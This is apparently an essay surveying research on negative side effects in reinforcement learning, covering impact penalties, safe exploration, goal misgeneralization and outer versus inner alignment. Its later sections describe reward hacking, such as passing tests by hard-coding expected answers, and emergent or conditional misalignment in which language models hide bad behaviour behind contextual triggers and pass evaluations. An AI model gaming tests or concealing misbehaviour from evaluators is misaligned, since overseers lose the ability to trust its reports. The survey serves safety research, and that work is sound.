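The formula is still in use, and so are several of its older parts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) builds a side-effect penalty from the agent's value estimates in imagined situations. The penalty counts only changes for the worse and uses the stepwise inaction baseline, on the grounds that this baseline penalizes each action once and never penalizes inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws on Turner's attainable utility preservation and describes it as assuming that the designer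 may have misspecified the reward. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a formula of the same form by a different route. Its utility is the outcome minus a weight times the rate of harm relative to a reference action, which a baseline policy can supply. One of its examples is surgery that leaves early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would have.

The old difficulty with λ also remains. *RLVP* (2026), on training agents with penalties for what they do on the way to a result, warns against ever optimizing a penalty by itself. Without a reward for the outcome, the agent falls into what the paper calls the inaction trap, and success went to zero in every run. The oracle would fall into it too, since doing nothing avoids every penalty and is therefore optimal for such a reward. Other advice in the paper is about learning. Its training recipe starts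 with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, which an oracle would not need, so that the agent encounters such behaviour at all. The recipe also adds credit for compliance, without which learning was slower and less stable.

Researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by language-model agents at the evaluation stage, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which addresses them during training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Automatic feedback about the downstream errors an agent had caused seemed instead to let agents go on granting favours while choosing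 safer ways to do so.

The remaining 24.1% is hard to interpret. The penalty may be too small, so that an optimal agent would still grant some harmful favours, or it may be large enough but the agents fail to act on it. In a gridworld, value iteration could show which explanation is right, but nobody can run it for a group of language models working on shared code.

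## The case for counting harm done during learning

Most scores for impact penalties came from the end of training and left out the damage agents did before then. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning object to this because they think damage counts whenever it happens and a good final policy doesn't undo it.

Harm done during learning is easy to overlook in the vase example because every episode started with an unbroken vase. In a real house, the vase would not be restored after each crossing. Take the earlier learner that faces a penalty of 5 and picks a route at random in 20% of crossings. It has a 10% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing, so after seven crossings the vase is more likely to be broken than not. The chance that it survives 100 crossings is about 3 in 100,000. The reward function passes the oracle's test, and the robot may well end up with the oracle's policy,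 but it will have broken the vase while learning.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, point out that nearly all reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, for example because the environment is reset periodically. They consider this assumption a poor fit for high-stakes uses, since a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

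### A survey that covers both kinds of harm

Lindner and colleagues refer readers to a survey for the side effects they exclude, but the survey covers more than those. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximize expected return in problems where it is important to perform reasonably well or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The survey's subject therefore includes a trained robot that violates a safety constraint because its optimal policy requires it, a case outside the category that Lindner and colleagues wanted to exclude.

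The methods in the survey confirm this. García and Fernández divide them into those that change the optimality criterion (what the agent tries to maximize) and those that keep the criterion but change how the agent explores.

An example from earlier work by Heger shows why someone might change the criterion. If we ignore a small term common to both policies, one has an expected return of 311 but sometimes returns only 44, while the other always returns 310. An agent that maximizes expected return prefers the first policy, while one that maximizes the worst possible return prefers the second. If a return of 44 means a wrecked robot, the oracle's policy will sometimes wreck the robot, and no improvement in learning will prevent it. Other methods in this family subtract a measure of risk from the return or limit that measure.

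García and Fernández note that most methods that change the criterion aim for a safe final policy, not safe exploration during learning. One such method subtracts the estimated probability of ending in an error state, such as a helicopter crash or a bankruptcy. To learn that probability, the agent has to crash or go bankrupt repeatedly.

The second family is much closer to what Lindner and colleagues set aside. An agent that explores by taking random actions may crash a helicopter constantly, so these methods start it from a teacher's demonstrations, let it ask the teacher what to do, or steer it away from actions whose results vary a lot. Demonstrations alone are not enough, because an agent that keeps learning will reach situations the teacher never showed it. In their earlier work, García and Fernández had the agent store the situations it had handled safely and follow the teacher whenever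 its current situation was too far from the nearest stored one. They later made the chance of following the teacher rise gradually with that distance, since waiting for the agent to cross a fixed threshold might be too late.

They also argue that agents need some outside knowledge in dangerous environments. An agent that explores randomly can label a state as undesirable only after visiting it, and by then the damage may be permanent.

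### A budget for harm

To keep an agent safe while it learns, researchers first need to state what it should avoid. The usual way is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds one or more cost functions to the ordinary problem of states, actions and rewards. With a single cost function, the agent's problem is to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, which we compute the same way with costs in place of rewards. The designer chooses the limit d.

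Suppose that, in the room with the vase, the penalty is removed from the reward and breaking the vase instead has a cost of 1. A robot that takes the short route with probability p has an expected return of 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p and an expected cost of p. Its return rises with p, so the best policy sets p equal to d, the limit on expected cost. With a limit of 0, the robot always goes around the vase. With a limit of 0.1, it takes the short route in a tenth of its crossings, has an average return of 4.2 and breaks about 10 vases in 100 episodes. The exploring learner broke about as many, but here even a perfect optimizer breaks them, because its return is highest when its expected cost reaches the limit.

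In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei propose constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. They prefer constraints to a penalty in the reward for two reasons. First, a designer can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. (In the vase example, we knew the right penalty only because we had already worked out the return of both routes.) Second, a fixed penalty that makes the final policy safe doesn't ensure that the agent is safe throughout training.

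A constraint deals with the first problem fairly directly. *Lagrangian* methods have the agent maximize J_r − λ(J_c − d), and during training they raise the weight λ while the cost J_c is above the limit d and lower it while the cost is below. In the room with the vase, the two routes are equally good at λ = 2, and the weight balances there, so the method can find the value that the designer would otherwise have to guess. But if λ starts at zero, it rises only because the agent breaks vases during training.

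Writing down the constraint doesn't make exploration safe, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. García and Fernández add that the limit is hard to choose and that constraints on the expected return or its variance don't prevent a fatal event in the short term. The average return can stay within the limit even if one run ends in a crash.

### Counting from the first step

Ray and colleagues also wanted a score that includes all of the agent's experience, not only its behaviour in separate tests. They proposed the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. For runs of equal length, the cost rate and the total cost rank algorithms in the same order. They preferred the cost rate because it also allows comparisons between runs of somewhat different lengths.

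They concede that a much longer run could "average away" early damage. In its first 100 crossings, the exploring learner takes about 580 steps and breaks about 10 vases, a cost rate of 0.017 vases per step. If it then stops exploring and makes another 900 crossings by the long route, the rate falls to 0.0017. It has still broken about 10 vases, and that total seems the better measure for anyone who has to replace them.

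OpenAI released the paper's test environments as *Safety Gym* in 2019. The stated hope was for something like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. In the simulations, a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding dangerous areas and objects. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5% of steps. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a run could contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the target.

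They compared five algorithms across 18 environments, with three runs in each. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore the cost. The other three are the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update. All figures are relative to PPO.

| Algorithm | Return at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost rate over training |
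| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to staying within the limit but lost two thirds or more of the return, and with a four-legged robot they earned almost none. CPO kept most of the return but also well over half of the excess cost. This surprised the researchers because an earlier study had found the opposite ordering.

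The middle column ignores the first 25 units of cost in an episode, while the cost rate in the last column includes them. The two columns also rank the Lagrangian methods differently. TRPO-Lagrangian has the safer final policy, but PPO-Lagrangian did slightly less damage over the whole of training. With three runs per environment, neither difference is large enough to take seriously, but they show how a researcher could choose a different algorithm depending on whether harm during learning counts.

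All of these algorithms learn from accidents. Ray and colleagues write that standard methods that don't store and reuse past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". This fits the Atari results of Saunders and colleagues.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a different restriction in 2012, which doesn't require a list of costs. García and Fernández explain it through *ergodicity*. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Many dangerous environments are not ergodic. For example, a helicopter that has crashed can't take off again.

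Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow only policies that preserve the agent's ability to return, with at least a probability that the user sets. Within that limit, the agent gets an exploration bonus for each move, proportional to the number of unknown neighbouring states the move would reveal. Without the restriction, such a bonus would send the agent into unfamiliar and possibly dangerous places.

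In the vase example, the rule would protect the vase even if no one had thought to mention it, as long as the state description includes whether the vase is whole. The agent can't restore a broken vase, so it may not break one. (Researchers have also used reversibility inside the reward, as an impact penalty.) But the rule requires a model of the environment, which the agent must either have from the start or learn. If the model doesn't include the fact that vases break, the agent can't predict that its action will be irreversible.

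Ray and colleagues object that reversibility is often irrelevant to whether an action is safe, because requiring it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A robot that could only take reversible actions couldn't make an omelette, for example. The requirement also permits harm that doesn't permanently change the state, such as blocking a fire exit for an hour and then moving away.

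### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Plaut and colleagues use an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why every guarantee in this area needs a substantial assumption. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing tells the agent which is which, so it can't safely try either action or ignore either one. Plaut and colleagues sort earlier work by how it avoids this problem. Some work assumes that errors are recoverable, some gives the agent knowledge in advance, and some lets the agent ask someone.

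Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent knowledge in the form of a cautious policy that is already safe, though not very good at the task. The policy might come from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a second policy explore and falls back on the cautious one when necessary. Before the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the algorithm checks whether

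(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

where γ is the discount factor and Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the discounted cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy from there on. The estimate is higher where the agent's model of the environment is more uncertain. Suppose the limit is 1 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.3. If the discounted estimate for the next action is 0.5, the agent may take it. If the estimate is 0.8, the total would exceed the limit and the cautious policy takes over. As the agent gathers data, its uncertainty shrinks and the fallback interrupts it less often.

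The exploring policy learns inside a simulation built from the agent's own model, where dangerous actions do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the real agent would have fallen back on the cautious policy, and the exploring policy then receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have received. This encourages the exploring policy to find routes that are safe and better than the cautious policy's. It also gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain.

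Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of training. They also prove that the agent's average shortfall per episode, compared with the best constrained policy, goes to zero as training continues. The proofs assume that the environment changes smoothly, with known constants, that its randomness is well behaved, and that the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is accurate. They also assume that the cautious policy is at least as safe, from every state, as the best constrained policy. Even under these assumptions, accidents can still happen, because the guarantee covers only expected cost.

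SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had come from a slightly wrong simulator. It was also used to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car ended up earning roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

For some systems, a limit on the average isn't enough. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, considers failures that must never happen. The designer supplies a *failure set* of forbidden states. Some states outside that set already make failure unavoidable, such as when a car is moving too fast to stop before a wall. The *safe set* contains every state from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. A *safety filter* checks each action before the agent takes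 it, and a perfect filter changes an action only if it might take the agent out of the safe set.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter doesn't make the final policy worse, contrary to a common assumption about such filters. The filter is part of the environment from the agent's perspective, so any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one. Every safe action remains available and every unsafe action is replaced with a safe one, so the best the agent can do with the filter is the best that any safe policy can do. A filter that also blocked some safe actions might block the best route. The proof requires that training starts inside the safe set and that a perfect filter exists.

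The comparison is with the best safe policy, which may earn less than the best policy overall. If the failure set includes a broken vase, the filtered robot learns the long route and earns 4, while an unfiltered robot could earn 6.

In their experiments, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars, or circle quickly without crossing a wall. One version of the filter simulated what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then tried to stop. It allowed no violations in any of five runs of either task, over 100,000 training steps in the first and 150,000 in the second. The final returns were at least as good as those of the unfiltered methods. Another version used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. Both versions used a fallback policy that the researchers had trained beforehand,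 and the counts exclude any failures during that earlier training.

Plaut and colleagues use the remaining way out of Heaven or Hell, which is to ask for help. At each step, their agent can ask a mentor what the mentor would do, and if it asks, it does the same. The goal is for the agent's average reward to approach the mentor's while its query rate falls toward zero. For example, if the number of queries equaled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million.

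This works only if the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, an assumption called *local generalization*. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a similar state, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's choice in the current state by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. The mentor's possible policies also have to be simple enough to learn. Earlier work by Plaut and others had given an algorithm that avoids catastrophe under these conditions. The 2025 paper proves that any algorithm with that guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in the long run, even where some mistakes are permanent. As far as its authors know, this is the first result of its kind that doesn't assume resets or recoverable errors. It is purely theoretical and describes what happens as the number of steps grows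 without limit, so it doesn't establish how many questions a real surgical robot would need to ask.

### Somebody has to say what is unsafe

Most of these methods assume that someone has already specified which outcomes count as harm. Wendl and colleagues need a cost function and a limit, and Oh and colleagues need a failure set. Their agents will protect the vase only if someone has included it in that specification. In the easier version of Safety Gym's goal-reaching task, for example, the scene contains one vase, and hitting it adds no cost. A robot could hit that vase in every episode and still have a cost rate of zero, provided it stayed out of the dangerous areas.

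These methods require the designer to specify what the agent should avoid, which the designer can't do for unforeseen side effects. A designer who thought of the vase could have included it in the reward function, and one who overlooked it there will also leave it out of a cost function. Writing the list of things to leave alone as constraints doesn't make it any less endless.

Ray and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what we want from one function to another. They answer that an agent could learn its cost function from human feedback, just as it can learn a reward function. They also conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than goals do, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. The second point seems right to me for common harms, but feedback helps less with harms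 that nobody foresaw.

People can label a broken vase as bad only after they have seen one, so at least one vase has to break first, ideally in a simulation.

This reply shows a limit on what safe exploration methods can prevent, but it doesn't show that harm during learning matters less. If a robot breaks a vase on its first crossing, the vase is still broken even if no cost function lists it. Impact penalties don't help at that stage if the designer phases them in late, as Turner and colleagues did.

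The reply also applies only in part to two of the methods. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule covers any irreversible change that the agent can represent and predict, including changes that nobody listed. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, the agent learns only from what its mentor does, so the mentor doesn't have to list anything and the agent doesn't have to observe rewards. A mentor who walks around vases out of habit would pass the habit on without ever having thought of it as a safety requirement. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor's behavior, so if the mentor tends to knock things over, the agent can do the same and still meet it.

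## The case that the reward function does not settle what a trained system does

A robot that has finished learning can still walk through the vase on every crossing, even with a penalty of 5, which is enough to make the oracle go around it. Lindner and colleagues set such harm aside as a matter of safe exploration, but this robot is no longer exploring and has learned to do the wrong thing competently. Some researchers attribute such policies to gaps in the agent's picture of the world, and others to the situations it met in training or to the training procedure.

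### A robot that can't tell where the rug is

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything that affects speed, but not that pushing the box over the rug makes the rug dirty. The robot therefore plans the fastest route and dirties the rug. The paper defines negative side effects as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out.

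By the oracle's test, though, the dirty rug is the same kind of side effect as the original broken vase. The robot's reward depends only on time, so an optimal policy crosses the rug whenever that is fastest. In the experiments, one agent never asks about side effects and follows the optimal policy for its task, which gives the upper bound on the harm. Another agent, which the paper calls the Oracle, knows every side effect in advance and gives the lower bound. Despite the shared name, the oracle that Lindner and colleagues imagine would behave like the first agent.

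The case changes if there is a penalty for dirtying the rug but the agent can't use it. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this while studying how agents can learn about side effects from people. In a 15-by-15 grid, each action takes one unit of time, and pushing the box incurs a penalty of 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another and none elsewhere. The agent collects feedback, such as approvals or corrections of its actions, and fits a model that predicts the penalty. It then replans to minimize the predicted penalty without giving up more than a set amount of task reward, called the slack. To find the smallest slack that avoids all harm, the researchers subtract the best return without the harmful actions from the best return with them. For the robot with the vase, that is 6 − 4 = 2, which is also the amount a penalty has to exceed.

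Feedback worked well when the agent could see the surface type. For example, random queries about the penalty significantly reduced the harm after 500 samples. When the agent could no longer see the surface type and could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, it got conflicting feedback about situations it couldn't tell apart and became worse at avoiding harm. A simulated car that should have slowed down for puddles had the same problem when its description of the road left out puddles and pedestrians.

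For example, suppose each push costs 1. The short route takes 4 pushes, two of them over the surface with the penalty of 10, and the long route takes 6 pushes that avoid it. The long route is much better, with a true cost of 6 against 4 + 20 = 24. But a robot that can't see the surface has to predict the same penalty p for every push. It estimates 4 + 4p for the short route and 6 + 6p for the long one, so the short route looks better whatever p is. Raising the penalty makes the problem worse, because the short route's apparent advantage, 2 + 2p, grows with p.

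The problem here is what the designer let the robot perceive, which is neither part of the reward function nor, in the ordinary sense, part of the learning algorithm. The reward function accounts for the rug, and the robot isn't exploring. A better learning algorithm wouldn't help much if it worked from the same single feature.

The same paper also describes a way to remove the harm without changing the agent. A simulated helper watches the robot's route and picks one of 24 changes to the room, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. After at most five demonstrations of the route, the helper could choose a change that avoided the harm while the reward function, the algorithm and the policy stayed the same. The oracle's test holds the environment fixed, so it can't detect the effect of such a change.

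### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an arcade-style game, the agent can see everything it needs. It starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

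The reward function was correct in both sets of levels, and an optimal policy for the test levels collects the coin. The agents had learned a rule, "go right", that earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal.

A variation of the experiment showed that two parts of the system had learned different wrong rules from the same correct reward. The training algorithm, PPO, trains an actor that chooses actions together with a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference between levels where a coin was visible and levels where it wasn't. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just in front of the wall, but the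 actor passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

They also developed a way to distinguish this failure from incompetence. They compare how probable a path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy without one. They could calculate both probabilities in a small gridworld where any open square could be the goal. Expressed as negative logarithms, where lower means more probable, the path of a misgeneralizing agent scored 14.1 as goal pursuit and 30 as aimless movement. The path of an agent that had simply got stuck scored 72 and 69, respectively. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, so for CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did.

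*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the cause more generally. Two versions of a trained system can do equally well on all the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Training doesn't distinguish between them, so which one it produces depends on the model's tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting point. In one of the paper's examples, which arose without anyone designing it, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and was penalised repeatedly. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its input included its past rewards.

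Missing a coin does no damage to the surroundings, so the CoinRun failure is a side effect only in the widest sense. A better example is the same paper's Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward by chopping trees. New trees grow faster when more trees are left, so the optimal policy spares them when they are scarce. The world never resets, and the agent learns as it goes. At first it chops rarely, and there are usually 10 trees. As it improves, its reward rises until it has cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world. It then gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave the last few trees alone. In the end, 6 to 9 trees are usually standing. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back on empty ground, the agent still cut them all down, and the loss was permanent.

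The deforestation appeared and later disappeared while the reward function stayed the same, and the oracle would never have caused it. Because this agent never stops learning, the damage also counts as harm during learning. But it came from skill rather than random trials, since the agent did little damage to the trees when it was a beginner acting at random.

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent exploiting a faulty reward function scores highly on it, while a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly because it pursues something else. A designer who finds a broken vase can therefore check the specified return, which doesn't require an oracle. A high return suggests that the reward function is at fault, but a low return is harder to interpret, since an agent with a faulty reward function can also be bad at its task.

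Several of these experiments come close to the comparison that matters here, because they hold the reward fixed and change something else. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. In a gridworld with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes. In long episodes, the agent trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and the shields were useless. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

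All of those changes were to the training situations. *CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to changing the algorithm. It compares a standard agent, which misgeneralized, with an agent called ACE, which kept learning in the test levels without reward information and reportedly went for the coin. The reward function didn't cause this difference, but the comparison can't show whether the algorithm or the levels it learned from did, because both changed.

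None of this shows how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they built many of their examples to display misgeneralization, and that such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. The 2% result may be reassuring, because so little variety helped so much, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. A designer who hasn't thought of the vase won't know to vary its position.

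### A short-sighted reward and a far-sighted training procedure

A system that recommends news articles can get better at predicting what people will click by learning more about its readers, or by changing who its readers are and what they like until they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the second method in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes.

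Developers often try to prevent this by making the system short-sighted, so that it gains nothing now from influencing its readers later. Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether that works. At each step, the agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on this choice and the previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Defected last time** | −0.5 | −1 |
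| **Cooperated last time** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperation is optimal only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. The researchers set γ to 0, so an optimal agent for that objective always defects. Cooperation is the bad outcome in this test because it represents a system that gives up some accuracy now to make its readers more predictable later.

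A simple learning algorithm with γ = 0 defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth of them with copies from the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often cooperated, even though the rewards were the same and every learner still had γ = 0. One likely reason is that this outer procedure compares learners after several steps, when those that cooperated earlier are benefiting. The researchers checked this with a different outer procedure, which produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

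Q-learning failed the test without any outer procedure. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It couldn't see its previous action, so it judged each action by its average reward. When the agent has been cooperating, its next cooperation usually earns 0, and when it has been defecting, its next defection usually earns −0.5. The two averages can therefore be close, even though defecting earns more whatever the previous action was.

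In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made readers' interests drift faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training, but only once accuracy was above 60%. The simulation included such drift by design, so the finding is that the training method increased it. The researchers' remedy was to rotate the learners through different copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own investment. This brought cooperation down to nearly the normal level in the small tests but didn't work well for the news service.

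How the oracle's test classifies these results depends on whether the short-sightedness (γ = 0) is part of the objective. If it is, the oracle defects, and the cooperation comes from the training procedure. If the real objective is the long-run total and γ = 0 only restrains the learner, the oracle cooperates too. In that case the harm is tied to the reward function, and the simple algorithm failed to find it. The same ambiguity came up when a discount decided whether the robot spared the vase.

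Krueger and colleagues call the problem one of specification. In their view, a performance measure specifies only the ends, while the choice of algorithm helps specify the means. If so, part of the specification is in the learning algorithm, and Lindner and colleagues' distinction between side effects tied to the reward function and side effects from the learning algorithm no longer separates what the designer asked for from how the agent learned it.

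### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility, has doubts about reasoning from optimal policies. In 2021, he said on AXRP that objective maximization seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties we want from a very capable AI. The following year, he argued that a trained agent does not, in general, try to get reward.

His argument starts from what reward does inside a learning algorithm. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the designer runs the agent and then changes the policy's parameters θ by

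α · G · ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action a that the agent took in state s, G is the return that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The return only scales this push, or reverses it when negative. Nothing in the formula makes the agent represent the reward, predict it or care about it. In CoinRun's training levels, each success involved both touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and the same update strengthened whatever had led the agent there.

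Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced animals that care about other things. Langosco and colleagues also make this comparison, noting that people tend to care more about food and love than about maximizing their number of descendants.

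Another objection is that some learning algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, so training eventually produces the oracle's policy. Turner answers that these proofs require the agent to try everything, which no agent could survive in the real world. His answer is persuasive for a robot in a city, but not for the robot in the room with the vase, which has two routes and a fresh vase each time. The gridworlds in which researchers tested impact penalties are much closer to the room, and there the exact agents did match a computed optimum. Turner's argument is also weaker for systems that plan by searching for high-reward actions, since those optimize reward by construction. He limited his original claim mainly to algorithms like REINFORCE and PPO, which don't plan this way. He has since become somewhat less confident about language models, because they have already read about reward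 before reinforcement learning starts.

Reward hacking mostly isn't a counterexample. A program that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its code earns a high return by an unintended route, but this doesn't show that the program wants reward, just as walking through the vase at c = 0 doesn't show that the robot wants reward. An oracle would do the same in both cases, and the oracle's test covers only what a policy does.

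Turner's argument therefore undermines the step from "the oracle would do this" to "a well-trained agent will do this". The test still works as a definition, because a reward function has an optimal policy whether or not any agent follows that policy.

### Outer and inner alignment

AI safety researchers also have other terms for much the same division. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is *outer misalignment*. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is *inner misalignment*, which includes goal misgeneralization.

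The oracle's test resembles the outer half of the distinction between outer and inner alignment, because both cover only the problems that remain when the learner makes no mistakes. Shah and colleagues describe a faulty specification as one whose optimal behaviour is undesirable, and Evan Hubinger's 2020 definition of outer alignment also concerns models that perform optimally.

However, outer alignment evaluates the whole objective, while the oracle's test determines where a single effect comes from, whether or not anyone minds it. An objective may therefore be outer aligned if its only side effect is harmless, such as oxygen released by a chemical plant. Outer alignment also gives a clearer result when several policies are optimal. If it requires all optimal models to behave acceptably, a reward that permits a broken vase fails, because one of the optimal policies breaks it. The oracle's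 test left that case open with the wording "would still occur".

The distinction between outer and inner alignment is useful for the harms in this section because it gives a separate name to a fully trained policy that has learned the wrong goal. It also allows for both faults at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which equates a misspecified goal with a failure of outer alignment, notes that a designer can specify the goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalize badly. The oracle's test detects only the first fault. If the penalty for breaking the vase is zero and the robot has also learned to head for anything shiny, an optimal policy still breaks the vase, so the test attributes the damage to the reward function and misses what the robot has learned.

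### Cheating that spreads

Since 2025, researchers have found that some language models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved in ways unrelated to those tasks. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work that found it after reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, and other work that found it after models learned to hack harmless tasks.

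By the oracle's test, the cheating is tied to the reward function, because it earns reward and an optimal policy may well do it. The misbehaviour in unrelated conversations is permitted in the sense used earlier. A reward function that scores only programming tasks doesn't score those conversations, so policies that do equally well at the programming are equally good however they behave elsewhere. CoinRun is a clearer case of a trained system departing from its reward, because the reward there covered the new levels and the agents failed to earn it.

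A method called *inoculation prompting* seems to offer a more direct test. The developer instructs the model to misbehave during training, which is supposed to make it behave better once the instruction is removed. If two models were trained with the same reward and differed only in this instruction, the reward function couldn't explain a difference in their later behavior. Such a difference would show that what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating depends on the context in which it cheats.

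A February 2026 critique by Maxime Riché and a co-author argues that conditionalization confounds the results, meaning that a model may learn to tie its bad behaviour to features of the training context instead of losing it. *Conditional misalignment* similarly warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model would then pass an evaluation that lacks the trigger but still misbehave when the trigger appears, so passing would be a poor reason to trust it. Even a hidden tendency would support the case that the reward function does not settle what a trained system does, since the instruction would have changed when the harm occurs while the reward stayed the same.

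### How much the 2021 definition claims

Lindner and colleagues can answer that their definition only sets the scope of their paper and doesn't predict what any trained system will do. A paper about impact penalties needs to establish whether a given penalty is right, and an agent that ignores the right penalty is not evidence against that penalty. The CoinRun result therefore doesn't refute the definition.

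This answer rebuts the charge that the definition is wrong. It responds less effectively to the charge that the definition is misleading, because the category it excludes covers much more than its label suggests. Most of the literature on safe exploration assumes that the agent needs protection while it learns. The agent that runs past the coin has finished learning, and limits on its exploration would not have helped it distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

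Lindner and colleagues also go slightly beyond their own definition. Just after giving it, they describe how designers repeatedly revise a reward function with no guarantee that the agent won't cause side effects in new situations, and they add that "such problems with misspecified reward functions" have occurred in practice. But failure in a new situation is also the typical symptom of misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward function is correct. A designer who responded by revising the reward function could spend a long time trying to fix something that was already right.

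Impact penalties are meant to stop real agents from doing damage, so a proof that the optimal policy leaves the vase intact helps only if training produces a policy close enough to the optimal one. In CoinRun, the agents behaved almost optimally on the training levels but still failed when the coin was moved. A near-perfect training score therefore doesn't establish that an agent will act optimally in other environments.

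## What the oracle is assumed to know

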